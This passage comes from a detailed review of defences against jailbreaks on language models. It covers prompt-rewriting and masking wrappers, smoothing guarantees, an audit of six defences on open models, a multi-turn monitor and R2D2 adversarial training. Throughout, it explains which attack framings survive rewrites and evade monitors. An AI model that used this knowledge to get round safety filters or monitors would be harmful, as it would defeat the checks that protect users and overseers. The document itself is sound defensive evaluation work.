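| Summarise | 5.3 | 26.7 | 63.1 |

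In these results, the rewrites that stop more PAIR prompts mostly reduce utility more, and the two that work best against PAIR have the two lowest AlpacaEval scores. Even a summary can leave much of the attack in place. In one of the paper's examples, PAIR had wrapped a request in a story set in a world where crime is legal. The summary left out that crime was legal but kept the fictional setting, the request and an instruction to begin the answer by agreeing.

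#### Choosing a rewrite for each prompt

Ji and colleagues therefore trained a small policy network to choose the rewrite. It reads the prompt and gives each of the seven options a probability. Its weights θ maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim p_a,\;T\sim\pi_\theta(x')}\big[-J(F(T(x')))\big]+\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_b,\;T\sim\pi_\theta(x)}\big[C(F(T(x)))\big]$$

Here p_a is a collection of jailbreak prompts, p_b is a collection of harmless prompts, T is the chosen rewrite and F is the target model. J is 1 if the model answers and −1 if it refuses. C is 1 if the answer to a harmless prompt is correct and −1 if not. The first term rewards refusing jailbreaks, and the second rewards correct answers to harmless prompts. To save computation, training scores one rewrite at a time and leaves out the vote.

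In the preprint of the same title by Ji, Hou and colleagues (2024), the network learned to favour summaries and markdown for jailbreaks, and spelling correction and the past tense for harmless prompts. It acts as a soft jailbreak detector that changes suspicious prompts more than ordinary ones. This avoids the conflict as long as the network can tell the two apart. If a jailbreak looks ordinary, the network will probably do little more than correct its spelling. The training set included GCG and PAIR prompts, so neither was a held-out attack.

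#### Results on three models

The next table compares SemanticSmooth using the learned policy with SmoothLLM using swap edits. Ji and colleagues used 150 harmful requests to generate attacks against the undefended models, then tried the resulting prompts on the defended ones. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Defence | GCG | PAIR | RandomSearch | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | None | 97.3 | 93.7 | 94.7 | 86.9 |
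| | SmoothLLM | 2.7 | 50.0 | 57.3 | 58.7 |
| | SemanticSmooth | 4.0 | 22.0 | 28.7 | 84.4 |
| Llama 2 7B | None | 91.3 | 83.3 | 63.3 | 90.4 |
| | SmoothLLM | 1.3 | 36.7 | 12.7 | 67.9 |
| | SemanticSmooth | 1.3 | 27.3 | 2.0 | 81.9 |
| GPT-3.5 | None | 53.3 | 76.0 | 85.3 | 94.8 |
| | SmoothLLM | 1.3 | 33.7 | 10.9 | 74.3 |
| | SemanticSmooth | 4.0 | 6.7 | 5.3 | 87.3 |

SmoothLLM already handles GCG, so the improvement is in the other columns. Most of it comes from the policy for choosing rewrites. When the wrapper picked them at random, PAIR succeeded 46.7% of the time on Vicuna, only slightly below SmoothLLM's 50%, and the AlpacaEval score was 68.2%.

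The utility results are good but uneven. On IFEval, which checks whether answers obey requirements such as a word limit, Llama 2's score fell from 44.7% to 31.1%. Ji and colleagues attribute this to Llama 2 being worse at following the rewriting instructions. Because the target model also does the rewriting, the defence is less effective for weak models.

A second experiment ran PAIR and RandomSearch directly against the defended models. The defence cut PAIR's success rate from 74.7% to 36% on Vicuna, from 19.3% to 2.7% on Llama 2 and from 57.3% to 22% on GPT-3.5. The 19.3% for undefended Llama 2 is far below the 83.3% in the table above, perhaps because the first experiment used prompts that had already proved effective. It is therefore safer to compare results within each experiment than between the two.

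Rewriting prompts takes time. On one graphics processor, Vicuna took 0.7 seconds per prompt undefended, about 8 with SmoothLLM and 51 with SemanticSmooth. Ji and colleagues report 3.4 seconds for SemanticSmooth on four processors. That is fifteen times faster, more than four processors would normally give, so something else in the set-up must have changed too.

#### Some gibberish has a meaning

When Vicuna paraphrased 100 GCG prompts, it dropped the gibberish suffix from 17 of them. In the other 83, it turned the suffix into a readable instruction, such as to answer in a certain tone, as a poem or as computer code.

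Ji and colleagues tested whether Vicuna was just inventing meanings for nonsense suffixes. They showed people the model's answer to one GCG prompt, along with two paraphrases of the same request, each made from a different suffix. People matched the answer to the right paraphrase 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. So at least some suffixes affect the answer in ways a paraphrase can express.

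This makes the distinction between suffix attacks and semantic jailbreaks a little less clear. If a suffix works partly by asking for a poem, a paraphrase that states this request explicitly could preserve part of the attack. That may be one reason GCG still succeeded on Vicuna 15.3% of the time after paraphrasing. ChatGPT, which Jain and colleagues used as their paraphraser, mostly ignored the suffix and defended better, though they tested a different version of Vicuna.

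### IBProtector: learning which words to hide

IBProtector tries to preserve only part of a prompt's meaning. In *Protecting Your LLMs with Information Bottleneck*, Liu, Wang and colleagues trained a small language model, the extractor, to select which tokens the target model sees. The method is named after the information bottleneck principle of keeping as little of an input as possible while still being able to predict the right output from it.

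The extractor gives every token t in the prompt a probability π_t of staying. The wrapper replaces the tokens it masks with full stops, and the target model answers the result once, with no vote. During training, each jailbreak comes with a refusal as its expected answer and each harmless prompt with a normal reply. The extractor minimises

$$L = L_{\text{info}} + w\,(L_M + \lambda L_{\text{con}}),\qquad L_M=\sum_t\left[\pi_t\log\frac{\pi_t}{r}+(1-\pi_t)\log\frac{1-\pi_t}{1-r}\right]$$

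L_info is small when the masked prompt makes the expected answer likely and the target model's predictions stay close to those for the full prompt. L_M is zero when every π_t equals r, so the default of r = 0.5 pushes the extractor towards keeping about half of the tokens. L_con penalises jumps in π_t between neighbouring tokens, which favours keeping consecutive words together. The constants w and λ set how much the last two terms count.

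The expected answers resolve the conflict, at least for the training prompts. For a jailbreak, the extractor learns to pass on the words that make the target model refuse, even if that ruins the story around them. Once again, the target model still has to do the refusing. Its weights don't change, but training needs gradients through them, so the method is only partly a black-box wrapper. Liu and colleagues outline a reinforcement learning version for closed models but didn't test it.

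On Vicuna-13B, IBProtector cut PAIR's success rate from 87.5% to 19.2% and GCG's from 82.5% to 1.7%. SemanticSmooth did almost as well in the same test, reducing the rates to 20.0% and 1.7%. The gap was much wider on Llama 2, where PAIR succeeded 16.7% of the time against IBProtector and 40.8% against SemanticSmooth.

The held-out attacks are more informative, since a learned mask could easily fit the attacks it saw in training. The team trained the mask on prompts from PAIR and GCG, then tested on prompts from AutoDAN, GPTFuzz and ReNeLLM. Together, these three attacks succeeded 88.6% of the time on undefended Vicuna, 49.2% with SemanticSmooth and 18.9% with IBProtector. On Llama 2, SmoothLLM raised the success rate from 29.0% to 35.5%. This may be the backfiring that the voting formula predicts, although SmoothLLM's edits may also have weakened Llama 2's refusals.

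Liu and colleagues also ran PAIR directly against the defended models, allowing it up to 20 rounds of three prompts for each of 50 requests. On Vicuna, it broke 92% of the requests without a defence, 96% with SmoothLLM, 86% with SemanticSmooth and 52% with IBProtector, the most effective of the three defences. SemanticSmooth had roughly halved PAIR's success rate in its own paper but lowered it by only six percentage points here, where PAIR was also stronger against the undefended model.

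IBProtector's effect on harmless prompts is less certain than the paper suggests. Vicuna answered 96.5% of trivia questions with the defence and 97.8% without it. This only measures whether the model replied, and a trivia question can lose several words and still be clear. A prompt like the baker's, with a sentence limit and a style to follow, would be a harder test. Liu and colleagues warn that prompts with many full stops may confuse other target models. When they set r low, the model sometimes replied that the request was unclear.

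### Damaging the prompt and then repairing it

Self-Denoised Smoothing, a 2024 method from several of the researchers behind SemanticSmooth, masks random words in copies of the prompt, has the language model fill the gaps, and takes a vote over the answers. The model is unlikely to guess the missing tokens of a GCG suffix. Missing words in a fluent jailbreak are much easier to guess from the surrounding sentences, so the repair probably restores some of the attack along with the request.

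Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, combined SmoothLLM's damage with SemanticSmooth's repairs. Their wrapper has four steps.

1. It makes several copies of the prompt, usually ten, and randomly inserts, replaces or deletes characters or words in each.
2. It repairs each copy with one of SemanticSmooth's seven rewrites, chosen at random or by a learned policy.
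3. The target model answers every repaired copy, and a judge marks each answer as a refusal or an acceptance.
4. If more than half are acceptances, the model answers the original question. Otherwise the wrapper returns one of the refusals.

The last step protects harmless users from bad rewrites, because the model answers their original prompt. It also makes a wrong vote more harmful. The paper writes "the original question" with the symbol it uses elsewhere for the bare harmful request, but a wrapper can't separate that request from the rest of a jailbreak. The wrapper presumably sends the whole original prompt, so a jailbreak that wins the vote would reach the model intact.

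The table shows results with the learned policies. In the "PAIR, direct" column, PAIR attacked the defended model. In the other attack columns, the prompts came from attacks on the undefended model. All figures are percentages, and a dash marks a result missing from the paper.

| Model | Defence | GCG | PAIR | PAIR, direct | AutoDAN-Turbo | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | None | 95.2 | 98 | – | 80 | 38.1 |
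| | SemanticSmooth | 2.2 | 22 | 28 | 44 | 35.4 |
| | Disrupt-and-Rectify | 0 | 20 | 22 | 38 | 36.7 |
| Llama 2 7B | None | 49.4 | 12 | – | 31 | 36.6 |
| | SemanticSmooth | 0 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 30.9 |
| | Disrupt-and-Rectify | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 33.6 |
| Qwen2.5 | None | 19.4 | 32 | – | 60 | 61.6 |
| | SemanticSmooth | 2.4 | 14 | 16 | 46 | 56.2 |
| | Disrupt-and-Rectify | 1.0 | 10 | 12 | 38 | 58.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | None | – | 56 | – | 64 | 63.2 |
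| | SemanticSmooth | – | 24 | 22 | 38 | 58.7 |
| | Disrupt-and-Rectify | – | 12 | 16 | 31 | 61.2 |

Adding damage helps slightly but consistently. The PAIR figures are all even numbers, which suggests a test of 50 requests. If so, the two-point gaps on Vicuna and Llama 2 are one request each, though the improvement on GPT-3.5 is larger. Most of the effect on GCG comes from the repair. Damage alone left attack success rates of 7.2% on Vicuna and 10.3% on Qwen2.5, while SemanticSmooth, which only rewrites, left 2.2% and 2.4%.

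Lin and colleagues worried that repairing the prompt might undo the damage. They argue that it doesn't, because the damage is local and the rewrite covers the whole prompt, and they show repaired prompts that differ from the originals. But different wording isn't enough to stop a semantic jailbreak. In their PAIR example, the repaired prompt still cast the model as a security expert at a technology company, although the model refused it. AutoDAN-Turbo's persuasive prompts still worked after the whole process more than 30% of the time on every model except Llama 2.

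All three teams describe their tests of PAIR against defended models as adaptive, but none redesigned the attack to get past the defence, for example by looking for framings that survive a summary. Ji and colleagues also ran RandomSearch against defended models, while Lin and colleagues used only PAIR. The results therefore don't show how well the rewrites would work against an attacker who had studied them.

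#### What the guarantee requires

The word "guaranteed" in the title refers to a theorem about smoothing in general. As before, let α be the probability that the model refuses one altered copy, and N the number of copies. The theorem says that the vote succeeds with probability at least 1 − ε if

$$\alpha \ge \frac12+\sqrt{\frac{1}{2N}\log\frac1\epsilon}$$

It follows from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average of independent trials is likely to stray from its expected value. It holds regardless of why copies fail, so it covers rewrites as well as typos.

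The bound is quite loose for small N, although Lin and colleagues call it tight. For ten copies and a 95% chance of success, it requires α to be at least 0.89, while the exact voting formula from the previous section gives about 0.70. With two copies, the bound requires a probability above 1, so it provides no guarantee for the fast two-copy version that the paper also recommends. That version did well in practice, keeping GCG's success rate at 1% or less on Llama 2 and taking 1.6 seconds per prompt, compared with 7.7 for ten copies.

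The larger difficulty is that a defender doesn't know α for an incoming prompt. To connect it to something the defender controls, the paper assumes that

$$\alpha(q)\ge\alpha(0)+Lq$$

where q is the share of the prompt that the wrapper damages. The paper calls L a Lipschitz constant, but a Lipschitz constant limits how fast a function can change. This inequality says that refusals must rise at least at a certain rate, which is a different claim and needs its own evidence. With α(0) = 0 and the paper's usual q of 5%, the theorem would need that little damage, plus the repair, to take the refusal rate on single copies from zero to 89%.

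This is plausible for a GCG suffix, but L may be close to zero for a jailbreak that relies on its story. In that case, no perturbation that leaves the request readable will meet the condition.

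## Six input defences tested on six models

Researchers who had designed one of the defences ran most of the tests so far, mainly on models from 2023 and 2024. In August 2026, Pratap and colleagues published an audit of six input defences, none of them their own, on six newer models. They used semantic jailbreaks and examined whether each defence's assumptions hold for such prompts.

### How the audit worked

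The six models are Google's Gemma 4, DeepSeek-R1, Microsoft's Phi-4, IBM's Granite 4.1, the Allen Institute's OLMo 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6. They have between 14 and 35 billion parameters, and anyone can download them. People who run these models on their own computers don't get the moderation that a hosted service adds, so they depend on the model's refusal training and whatever wrapper they install.

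The team wrote some of the 100 single-turn prompts and collected the rest from more than 40 public sources, including Reddit, GitHub and Discord. Many of the prompts set up a role-play, a persona or a hypothetical scenario. A prompt counted as semantic only if it read as ordinary fluent text and contained no short passage whose removal would stop it from working.

For each defence, the team stated the main assumption and predicted the results if semantic jailbreaks violate it. They report finalising these predictions before looking at the data.

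| Defence | Setting | Assumption | Prediction if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothLLM | Ten copies, 10% of characters swapped | A few changed characters break the attack | Success rate at or above the undefended rate |
| Erase-and-Check | Deletions from the end, up to 10%, 30% or 50% of the prompt | The attack is a block of text at the end | The same success rate at every depth |
| Self-Denoised Smoothing | Seven copies, 30% of tokens masked and refilled | Refilling removes the attack and keeps the request | Results follow the model's own behaviour |
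| SemanticSmooth | Seven rewrites | Rewriting breaks the attack | Success rate at or above the undefended rate |
| Perplexity filter | Five thresholds | Attacks are improbable text | Almost no detections |
| Sequential monitor | A check after each of four turns | Harmful turns raise a running score | Rare, late or random alarms |

The predictions for SmoothLLM and SemanticSmooth are hard to get wrong, because either no change or an increase of any size would count as confirmation.

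The team says it used each defence's default settings, but it probably tested the weaker version of SemanticSmooth. Most of that defence's published advantage came from a trained policy that picks a rewrite for each prompt, and the audit's settings list seven rewrites but no policy.

The judge was Llama Guard 3, a classifier that Meta trained to recognise unsafe text, and three people checked a subset of its labels. In *Evolving Security in LLMs*, Shang and Wei (2025) tested the same classifier on 2,000 hand-labelled answers. It missed 41% of the harmful answers and wrongly flagged about 2% of the safe ones. With those error rates, even an attack that always worked would have a measured success rate of 59%. The audit contains rates as high as 75.7%, so the judge must have caught a larger share of the harmful answers there, perhaps because the team gave it a scoring rubric, but it is unclear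 how many it missed.

### Results on single prompts

The figures are attack success rates in per cent.

| Model | No defence | SmoothLLM | Erase-and-Check | Self-Denoised | SemanticSmooth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 0 | 4 | 11 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Phi-4 14B | 24 | 38 | 20 | 36 | 32 |
| Granite 4.1 30B | 56 | 49 | 43 | 28 | 62.5 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
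| Qwen 3.6 35B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean | 13.3 | 15.2 | 13.2 | 10.7 | 16.0 |

According to Pratap and colleagues, four of the six models refused all 100 prompts without any defence. Phi-4 and Granite accounted for nearly all the successful jailbreaks, whichever defence was used. No defence worked best for both models. SmoothLLM raised Phi-4's jailbreak rate from 24% to 38%, while Self-Denoised Smoothing halved Granite's from 56% to 28%.

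The choice of model mattered more than the choice of input defence. With no defence, a model from the group of four did better on these prompts than Phi-4 or Granite did with any of the defences.

Even with no successes in 100 attempts, the true success rate could be as high as about 4%. The zeros may also partly reflect the prompts. The sample prompt in the paper sets up a role-play and then asks the model only to confirm that it has understood. A model could accept the role, reply with a few harmless words and still count as safe.

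Public jailbreaks also become less effective as developers train models against them. An earlier study from the same group, *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (Jaiswal, Pratap and colleagues, 2026), found that success rates on small models ranged from 50% for prompts in one collection to zero for those from a Reddit jailbreaking forum. If the audit's collection includes many old prompts, the four models may be less robust to new ones than the table suggests.

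A defence can't lower an attack success rate that is already zero, so the evidence on benefits comes from only two models, Phi-4 and Granite.

### Why each defence failed, according to the audit

#### SmoothLLM

Pratap and colleagues conclude that α, the chance that an edited copy fails to jailbreak the model, is close to zero for these prompts. The vote then mostly gives the same result as the model would without it.

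They suggest that the increase on Phi-4 occurs because the typos leave the story intact but damage the surface wording that the model's refusals depend on. This would make a borderline model comply but wouldn't change the response of one that refuses firmly. If so, heavier editing should make Phi-4 even worse, but they didn't test this.

The vote could also be the cause, since it can amplify a jailbreak that already works on most tries. Results for each of the ten edited copies of a prompt could help distinguish these explanations. A single edited copy should succeed more often than the original prompt if typos weaken refusals, and about as often if the vote is the cause. The team reports only the outcomes of the votes and infers α from them.

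#### Erase-and-Check

Erase-and-Check had an attack success rate of 13.16% at all three depths, which deleted an average of 40, 118 and 198 tokens. In each of the 1,800 records, the filter classified the shortened versions of the prompt as either all safe (84% of records) or all unsafe (16%). Deleting a suffix would normally produce a mixture, because the filter would classify the versions without it differently. The team concludes that the harmful intent is spread through the whole prompt, so deleting tokens from the end cannot isolate it.

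This is plausible for a role-play, but the rates are suspiciously equal. A model's answers usually vary between runs, so three separate runs should differ by a few successes even if depth has no effect. The team may have judged one answer per prompt and counted it at each depth. The rate would then change only if the filter's result changed, and the match would be weaker evidence than it looks.

The unsafe records are also puzzling. Erase-and-Check rejects a prompt if the filter flags any version of it, so it should have blocked all 283, but Pratap and colleagues count 91 of them as jailbreaks that the defence missed. If "unsafe" refers to the filter's verdict, enforcing that verdict would have cut the average success rate from 13.2% to 8.1%.

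#### Self-Denoised Smoothing

The team explains Self-Denoised Smoothing's results by saying that the model can guess the masked words in a role-play prompt from the 70% of words that remain, and so rebuilds the attack.

Granite doesn't fit this account well. Masking halved the jailbreak success rate on Granite, which is a large effect for a defence the team describes as adding noise. The team says that masking sometimes removes enough of the role-play to help. Perhaps Granite instead fills in the gaps poorly and produces prompts too garbled to work as jailbreaks. If so, it would garble harmless prompts too, but the audit includes no harmless prompts that could show this.

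#### SemanticSmooth and the perplexity filter

SemanticSmooth's faithful rewrites preserve these attacks, and the team suggests that some even help the attacker by wording the request in a way that refusal training didn't cover. *PandaGuard* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) provides some independent support for this. It used past-tense rewriting, which is one of SemanticSmooth's seven rewrites, as an attack, with an average success rate of 13%.

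However, the increases in the audit are too small to show that the rewrites did harm. The audit used 200 conversations per model with SemanticSmooth and 100 without a defence. With samples of that size, chance alone would produce a gap as large as Phi-4's about 15% of the time and one as large as Granite's about 28% of the time.

The perplexity filter detected nothing in 3,000 checks. Its designers had warned that it doesn't catch handwritten prompts. The audit's prompts had perplexity at or below that of ordinary text, so lowering the threshold enough to catch them would also block most harmless prompts.

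### How much of the change comes from the defences

The perplexity filter never triggered, yet the success rates with it differ from those without a defence. The rate fell from 24% to 11% for Phi-4 and from 56% to 52% for Granite, but rose from 0% to 5% for Gemma and to 1.2% for DeepSeek. A separate rule based on token ratios filtered 803 of the 3,000 records, which might explain the decreases. It can't explain the increases, because filtering a jailbreak prompt can't make the model answer it.

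Something else must therefore have changed between runs, such as random variation in the answers, the way the software passed on the prompts, or the judge's decisions. Phi-4's rate fell 13 points with a perplexity filter that never flagged a prompt, which is almost as large a change as its 14-point rise with SmoothLLM. Running the undefended models several times would have shown how much the rates vary from run to run, but the baseline has only one answer per prompt.

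#### Eleven results above baseline

Pratap and colleagues emphasise that 11 of the 30 single-turn results, counting the perplexity filter, are higher than the same model's rate without a defence. They take this as evidence that defences can make models less safe, but the count is less striking when broken down.

- **Defences that only block.** Five of the 11 come from Erase-and-Check and the perplexity filter. In their standard form, neither changes the prompt that the target model reads, so neither can cause a jailbreak.
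- **Models that start at zero.** Seven of the 11, including those five, are on models with a baseline of zero, where a single success is enough for an increase and a decrease is impossible.
- **Models that could move either way.** On Phi-4 and Granite, four results are above baseline and six are below.

The only large increases in the remaining results are on Phi-4, with SmoothLLM and Self-Denoised Smoothing.

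#### Testing the largest changes

Researchers usually check whether a difference could be due to chance by calculating p, the probability of a gap at least that large if the defence had no effect. They often accept a result when p is below 0.05. With 30 comparisons and no real effects, we would still expect one or two to pass that test. A simple correction divides 0.05 by 30, lowering the threshold to about 0.0017.

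Phi-4's rise with SmoothLLM has a p-value of about 0.03, which is not significant after correction. Granite's fall with Self-Denoised Smoothing remains significant, with a p-value of about 0.00006. Phi-4's rise from 24% to 36% with Self-Denoised Smoothing has a p-value of about 0.06, which is not significant even without the correction. The best-supported effect of a wrapper in the single-turn results is therefore Granite's improvement, though the team highlights the harm to Phi-4.

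Software errors stopped 43 of the 600 Self-Denoised runs, and the reported rates cover only the completed ones. If seven of the failed runs were Granite's, which is about its share, and all seven would have been jailbreaks, Granite's rate would be about 33%, which would still pass the corrected test.

A paired test might show that the Phi-4 result is statistically significant. The team ran the same prompts with and without SmoothLLM, but used a test that treats the two sets of answers as unrelated. A paired test uses only the prompts whose outcome changed. If SmoothLLM made 14 more prompts succeed and stopped none, p would be about 0.0001. If it stopped all 24 that had worked and made 38 others succeed, p would be about 0.1. The team has released its records, so other researchers can run the paired test.

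#### What the audit left out

None of the prompts was an adaptive attack. The failures therefore count more heavily against the defences, since the attacker made no effort to get past them. The low rates are also weak evidence of how the defences would perform against a determined attacker.

The audit also did not measure over-refusal or utility, so Granite's lower rates may have come at the expense of ordinary requests.

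### Attacks spread over four turns

The sixth defence, the sequential monitor, is for attacks that split a harmful goal into several innocent-looking messages. It reads the conversation after each turn and decides whether to stop it. Its designers left open how to combine the evidence from different turns, so Pratap and colleagues chose a standard method called CUSUM, which updates a running total:

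$$G_i=\max(0,\;G_{i-1}+\ell_i),\qquad G_0=0$$

Here ℓᵢ is positive when turn i looks more like part of an attack and negative when it looks more like ordinary conversation. The monitor stops the conversation when G reaches a set threshold. For a given rate of false alarms, this rule minimises the worst-case delay in detecting a change, at least in the limit of very rare false alarms. This requires harmful turns to have positive scores on average and harmless turns to have negative ones. A polite, harmless-looking message adds little or nothing to G, even when the conversation is heading towards a harmful answer.

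The team ran 1,000 four-turn conversations on each model. The figures are percentages.

| Model | Success on single prompts, no defence | Success over four turns, with monitor | Conversations with an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3.1 | 0 | 5.0 | 0.6 |
| Gemma 4 | 0 | 21.0 | 26.8 |
| Qwen 3.6 | 0 | 34.9 | 17.9 |
| Phi-4 | 24 | 56.1 | 7.3 |
| Granite 4.1 | 56 | 59.9 | 17.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0 | 75.7 | 12.7 |

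The four models with identical results on single prompts had attack success rates ranging from 5.0% to 75.7% here. DeepSeek went from no successful attacks to the highest rate of all six models. The two tests used different prompts and numbers of conversations, but that is unlikely to explain gaps this large. A model's refusal of single-turn role-plays is therefore a poor guide to how it will handle a request spread over several turns. With only six models, the results can't rule out a weaker relationship between the two, especially since Phi-4 and Granite did badly on both tests.

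The monitor is harder to assess because the team didn't run the four-turn attacks without it. It raised an alarm in 306 of the 2,526 successful jailbreaks, or 12%, whereas its designers had reported a 93% success rate on their own benchmark. It also raised an alarm in 15% of the conversations without a successful jailbreak.

Pratap and colleagues count those alarms as false positives, but these conversations appear to have been attacks too, so some of the alarms may have been right. If the monitor stopped an attack before the model gave a harmful answer, they would count that success as a false alarm. The low detection rate is a more serious problem. The team scored turns with two methods, one based on keywords and one on a language model, and reports only their combined results, so one may have done much better than the other.

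### Other comparisons across models

#### A benchmark in which every defence helped

Unlike the audit, Shen and colleagues found a consistent benefit from input defences. They tested 49 models against 19 attacks with nine defences, including SmoothLLM, SemanticSmooth, paraphrasing and a perplexity filter. Every defence lowered the overall attack success rate, typically by a third to a half for a given model. Paraphrasing and SemanticSmooth were among the most effective, even though the attacks included handwritten role-plays.

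Differences in method may explain some of this disagreement. The benchmark's main results are averages over many models and attacks, and an average can fall while the rate for one model rises. The benchmark's most successful attack, RandomSearch, succeeded 24% of the time on average. RandomSearch computes a suffix that rewriting can remove, whereas the audit's prompts have no suffix.

The benchmark also used Llama 3.1 8B to rewrite the prompts for every target model. Llama has its own refusal training and may soften a harmful request or refuse to rewrite it, as ChatGPT sometimes did for Jain and colleagues. A weak target model would then benefit from a safer model's refusal training, which it wouldn't if it rewrote its own prompts.

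The results also depend on how answers are scored. Shen and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the judge gave the answer the maximum score of 10, so a rewritten prompt that produced a vaguer harmful answer would count as a success for the defence. When they compared judges, a list of refusal phrases barely agreed with the language models. Cohen's kappa was between 0.07 and 0.13, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. *TeleAI-Safety* (2025), a newer collection of test tools, has 19 ways of evaluating answers.

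Unlike the audit, the benchmark measured the defences' effect on token use and answer quality. The smoothing methods used up to five times as many tokens as an undefended model, and some defences reduced answer quality by up to 25%. The perplexity filter did little damage but gave less protection, and the team considers a single paraphrase a practical compromise.

#### Retesting prompts that had already worked

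In *A Comprehensive Study of Jailbreak Attack versus Defense for Large Language Models*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024) compared seven defences on three older models. They first ran nine attacks without a defence, then measured how many of the successful prompts still got past each defence. The table shows their results for SmoothLLM and RA-LLM, the wrapper that randomly drops parts of the prompt. The last column shows how many of 805 harmless prompts each defence let through. All figures are percentages, and a dash means the attack was not tested.

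| Defence | Model | GCG | PAIR | Handwritten templates | Average over attacks | Harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothLLM | Llama 2 7B | 0 | 77.3 | 35.2 | 33.9 | 93.8 |
| | Vicuna-7B | 15.3 | 70.9 | 67.7 | 65.2 | 89.1 |
| | GPT-3.5 | – | 78.9 | 44.6 | 64.6 | 94.2 |
| RA-LLM | Llama 2 7B | 0 | 59.7 | 57.9 | 38.1 | 88.4 |
| | Vicuna-7B | 9.7 | 23.4 | 41.8 | 40.6 | 75.5 |
| | GPT-3.5 | – | 54.3 | 15.2 | 48.0 | 83.4 |

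As in earlier tests, random changes stopped most GCG prompts but far fewer fluent ones. RA-LLM stopped more attacks than SmoothLLM on Vicuna and GPT-3.5 but also blocked more harmless prompts, up to a quarter of them on Vicuna. The averages for Llama 2 are slightly too low because one of the nine attacks never succeeded on that model and Xu and colleagues entered it as 0%. Without that attack, SmoothLLM's average is 38.1%.

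This design never retests prompts that failed without a defence, so it would miss any that a defence made successful, which is the kind of harm the audit looked for. It also makes defences look somewhat better than they are, because a jailbreak that works once may fail the next time even without a defence, and the study counts that failure as the defence's effect. The audit avoided both problems by running every prompt with and without each defence.

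#### Ciphers and nested prompts

Shang and Wei tested SmoothLLM and two other defences on ten models from the Llama, Mistral and GPT families. They used four attacks with 500 prompts each and measured

$$\text{PE}=\frac{\text{ASR}_N-\text{ASR}_P}{\text{ASR}_N}$$

where ASR_N is the attack success rate without protection and ASR_P the rate with it. PE is 1 if the defence stops every attack and negative if it makes the model easier to jailbreak.

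SmoothLLM kept the success rate of requests written in a cipher below 5% across various models. The model needs the exact characters to decode such a request, so random edits can ruin it. SmoothLLM did poorly against ReNeLLM, which hides a request inside a harmless-looking task, and on GPT-4 Turbo it made that attack more successful. This gives some support to the idea that SmoothLLM can make fluent jailbreak prompts more effective. However, Shang and Wei describe SmoothLLM as also paraphrasing and retokenising prompts, so their version may differ from the original, and the result isn't a clean replication of the Phi-4 result.

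Combining defences also worked better than using one. The three defences combined were SmoothLLM, an instruction that tells the model to put safety first, and Llama Guard used as a filter. On Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, pairs of these defences improved protection by 62% on average over a single defence, and all three together improved it by 72%. The instruction and Llama Guard each work differently from SmoothLLM, so they may catch attacks that its random edits miss.

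#### Lightweight defences on small models

In the earlier study, Jaiswal and colleagues tested five lightweight defences on six models with one to four billion parameters. The defences were a keyword filter, a protective system prompt, a comparison with known attacks, a vote over several answers, and a second model that checks the answer before the user sees it. None edits the prompt's wording the way SmoothLLM or SemanticSmooth does.

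Checking the model's answer worked best: no jailbreak succeeded on Qwen3 4B or DeepSeek-R1 1.5B, and about 9.5% succeeded on Llama 3.2 1B. The keyword filter was the weakest defence, and about 42% of jailbreaks got past it on Llama 3.2 3B. Checking the answer has an advantage against semantic jailbreaks because a harmful answer may be easy to recognise even when the prompt looks harmless.

These results show how the defences compare with each other, but not how much each one helped, because the team used 73 prompts without defences and a different, harder set of 74 with them. On DeepSeek-R1 1.5B, one of the 73 prompts (about 1%) succeeded without a defence, while about 13% to 15% of the harder set succeeded against the voting defence. The increase could come from the harder prompts, the vote or both. Many of the undefended runs also timed out. Qwen3 4B completed none of its 73, so its recorded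 total of zero jailbreaks doesn't measure its safety.

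## Training against searched prompts: R2D2

Most of the wrappers in the previous sections rely on the target model to refuse the altered prompt, so they add little to a model that refuses unreliably. Adversarial training tries to make the model's refusals more reliable. The obvious way to protect a model from GCG is to run GCG during training and teach the model to refuse the prompts it finds, but in 2023 this seemed to require far too much computation.

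### The 2023 attempt without a search

Jain and colleagues trained the model on a mix of ordinary instructions and handwritten harmful prompts, which they took from a large Anthropic collection. On about one training step in five, the model saw a harmful prompt with a stock refusal as the correct answer.

| Training | Plain harmful requests answered | Same requests with GCG | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
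| Ordinary instructions only | 95 | 96 | 48.5 |
| Harmful prompts mixed in from the start | 94 | 96 | 45.0 |
| Harmful prompts mixed in afterwards, for 500 steps | 89 | 95 | 47.4 |

The handwritten prompts contained no computed suffixes, and GCG unsurprisingly still worked. The models also answered at least 89% of the plain requests, so the training had barely taught them to refuse. The experiment therefore can't show whether firmer refusals would have withstood GCG.

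Llama 2 7B Chat, which Meta had trained through several rounds of handwritten attacks, gives better evidence on this. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024), a set of harmful requests with a standard testing procedure, included this model. It answered none of the benchmark's 200 standard requests without an attack, but GCG succeeded on 34.5% of them. Training on handwritten attacks can therefore produce firm refusals that a search still gets past.

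Jain and colleagues called training on searched prompts computationally infeasible because the search was too slow. They noted that a single GCG string could take hours to find, even on several graphics processors, and estimated that such attacks need 100,000 to a million times as much computation as attacks on image classifiers. Faster text searches existed, but they weren't strong enough to jailbreak a chat model.

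### How R2D2 works

Mazeika and colleagues introduced an adversarial training method called R2D2 (Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense) alongside their benchmark. It starts each search from suffixes found against the previous version of the model, rather than from scratch. One training step changes the model only slightly, so a suffix that nearly worked before is a good starting point. The idea comes from methods for speeding up adversarial training on images.

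R2D2 keeps a pool of 180 cases. Each consists of an attack prompt x and a target string t, the opening of an answer that complies with the request. In each of the 500 training iterations, it does the following:

1. It draws eight cases at random from the pool.
2. It runs five GCG steps on each of the eight prompts against the current model, then keeps the changed prompts in the pool.
3. It calculates three losses and updates the model's weights once.

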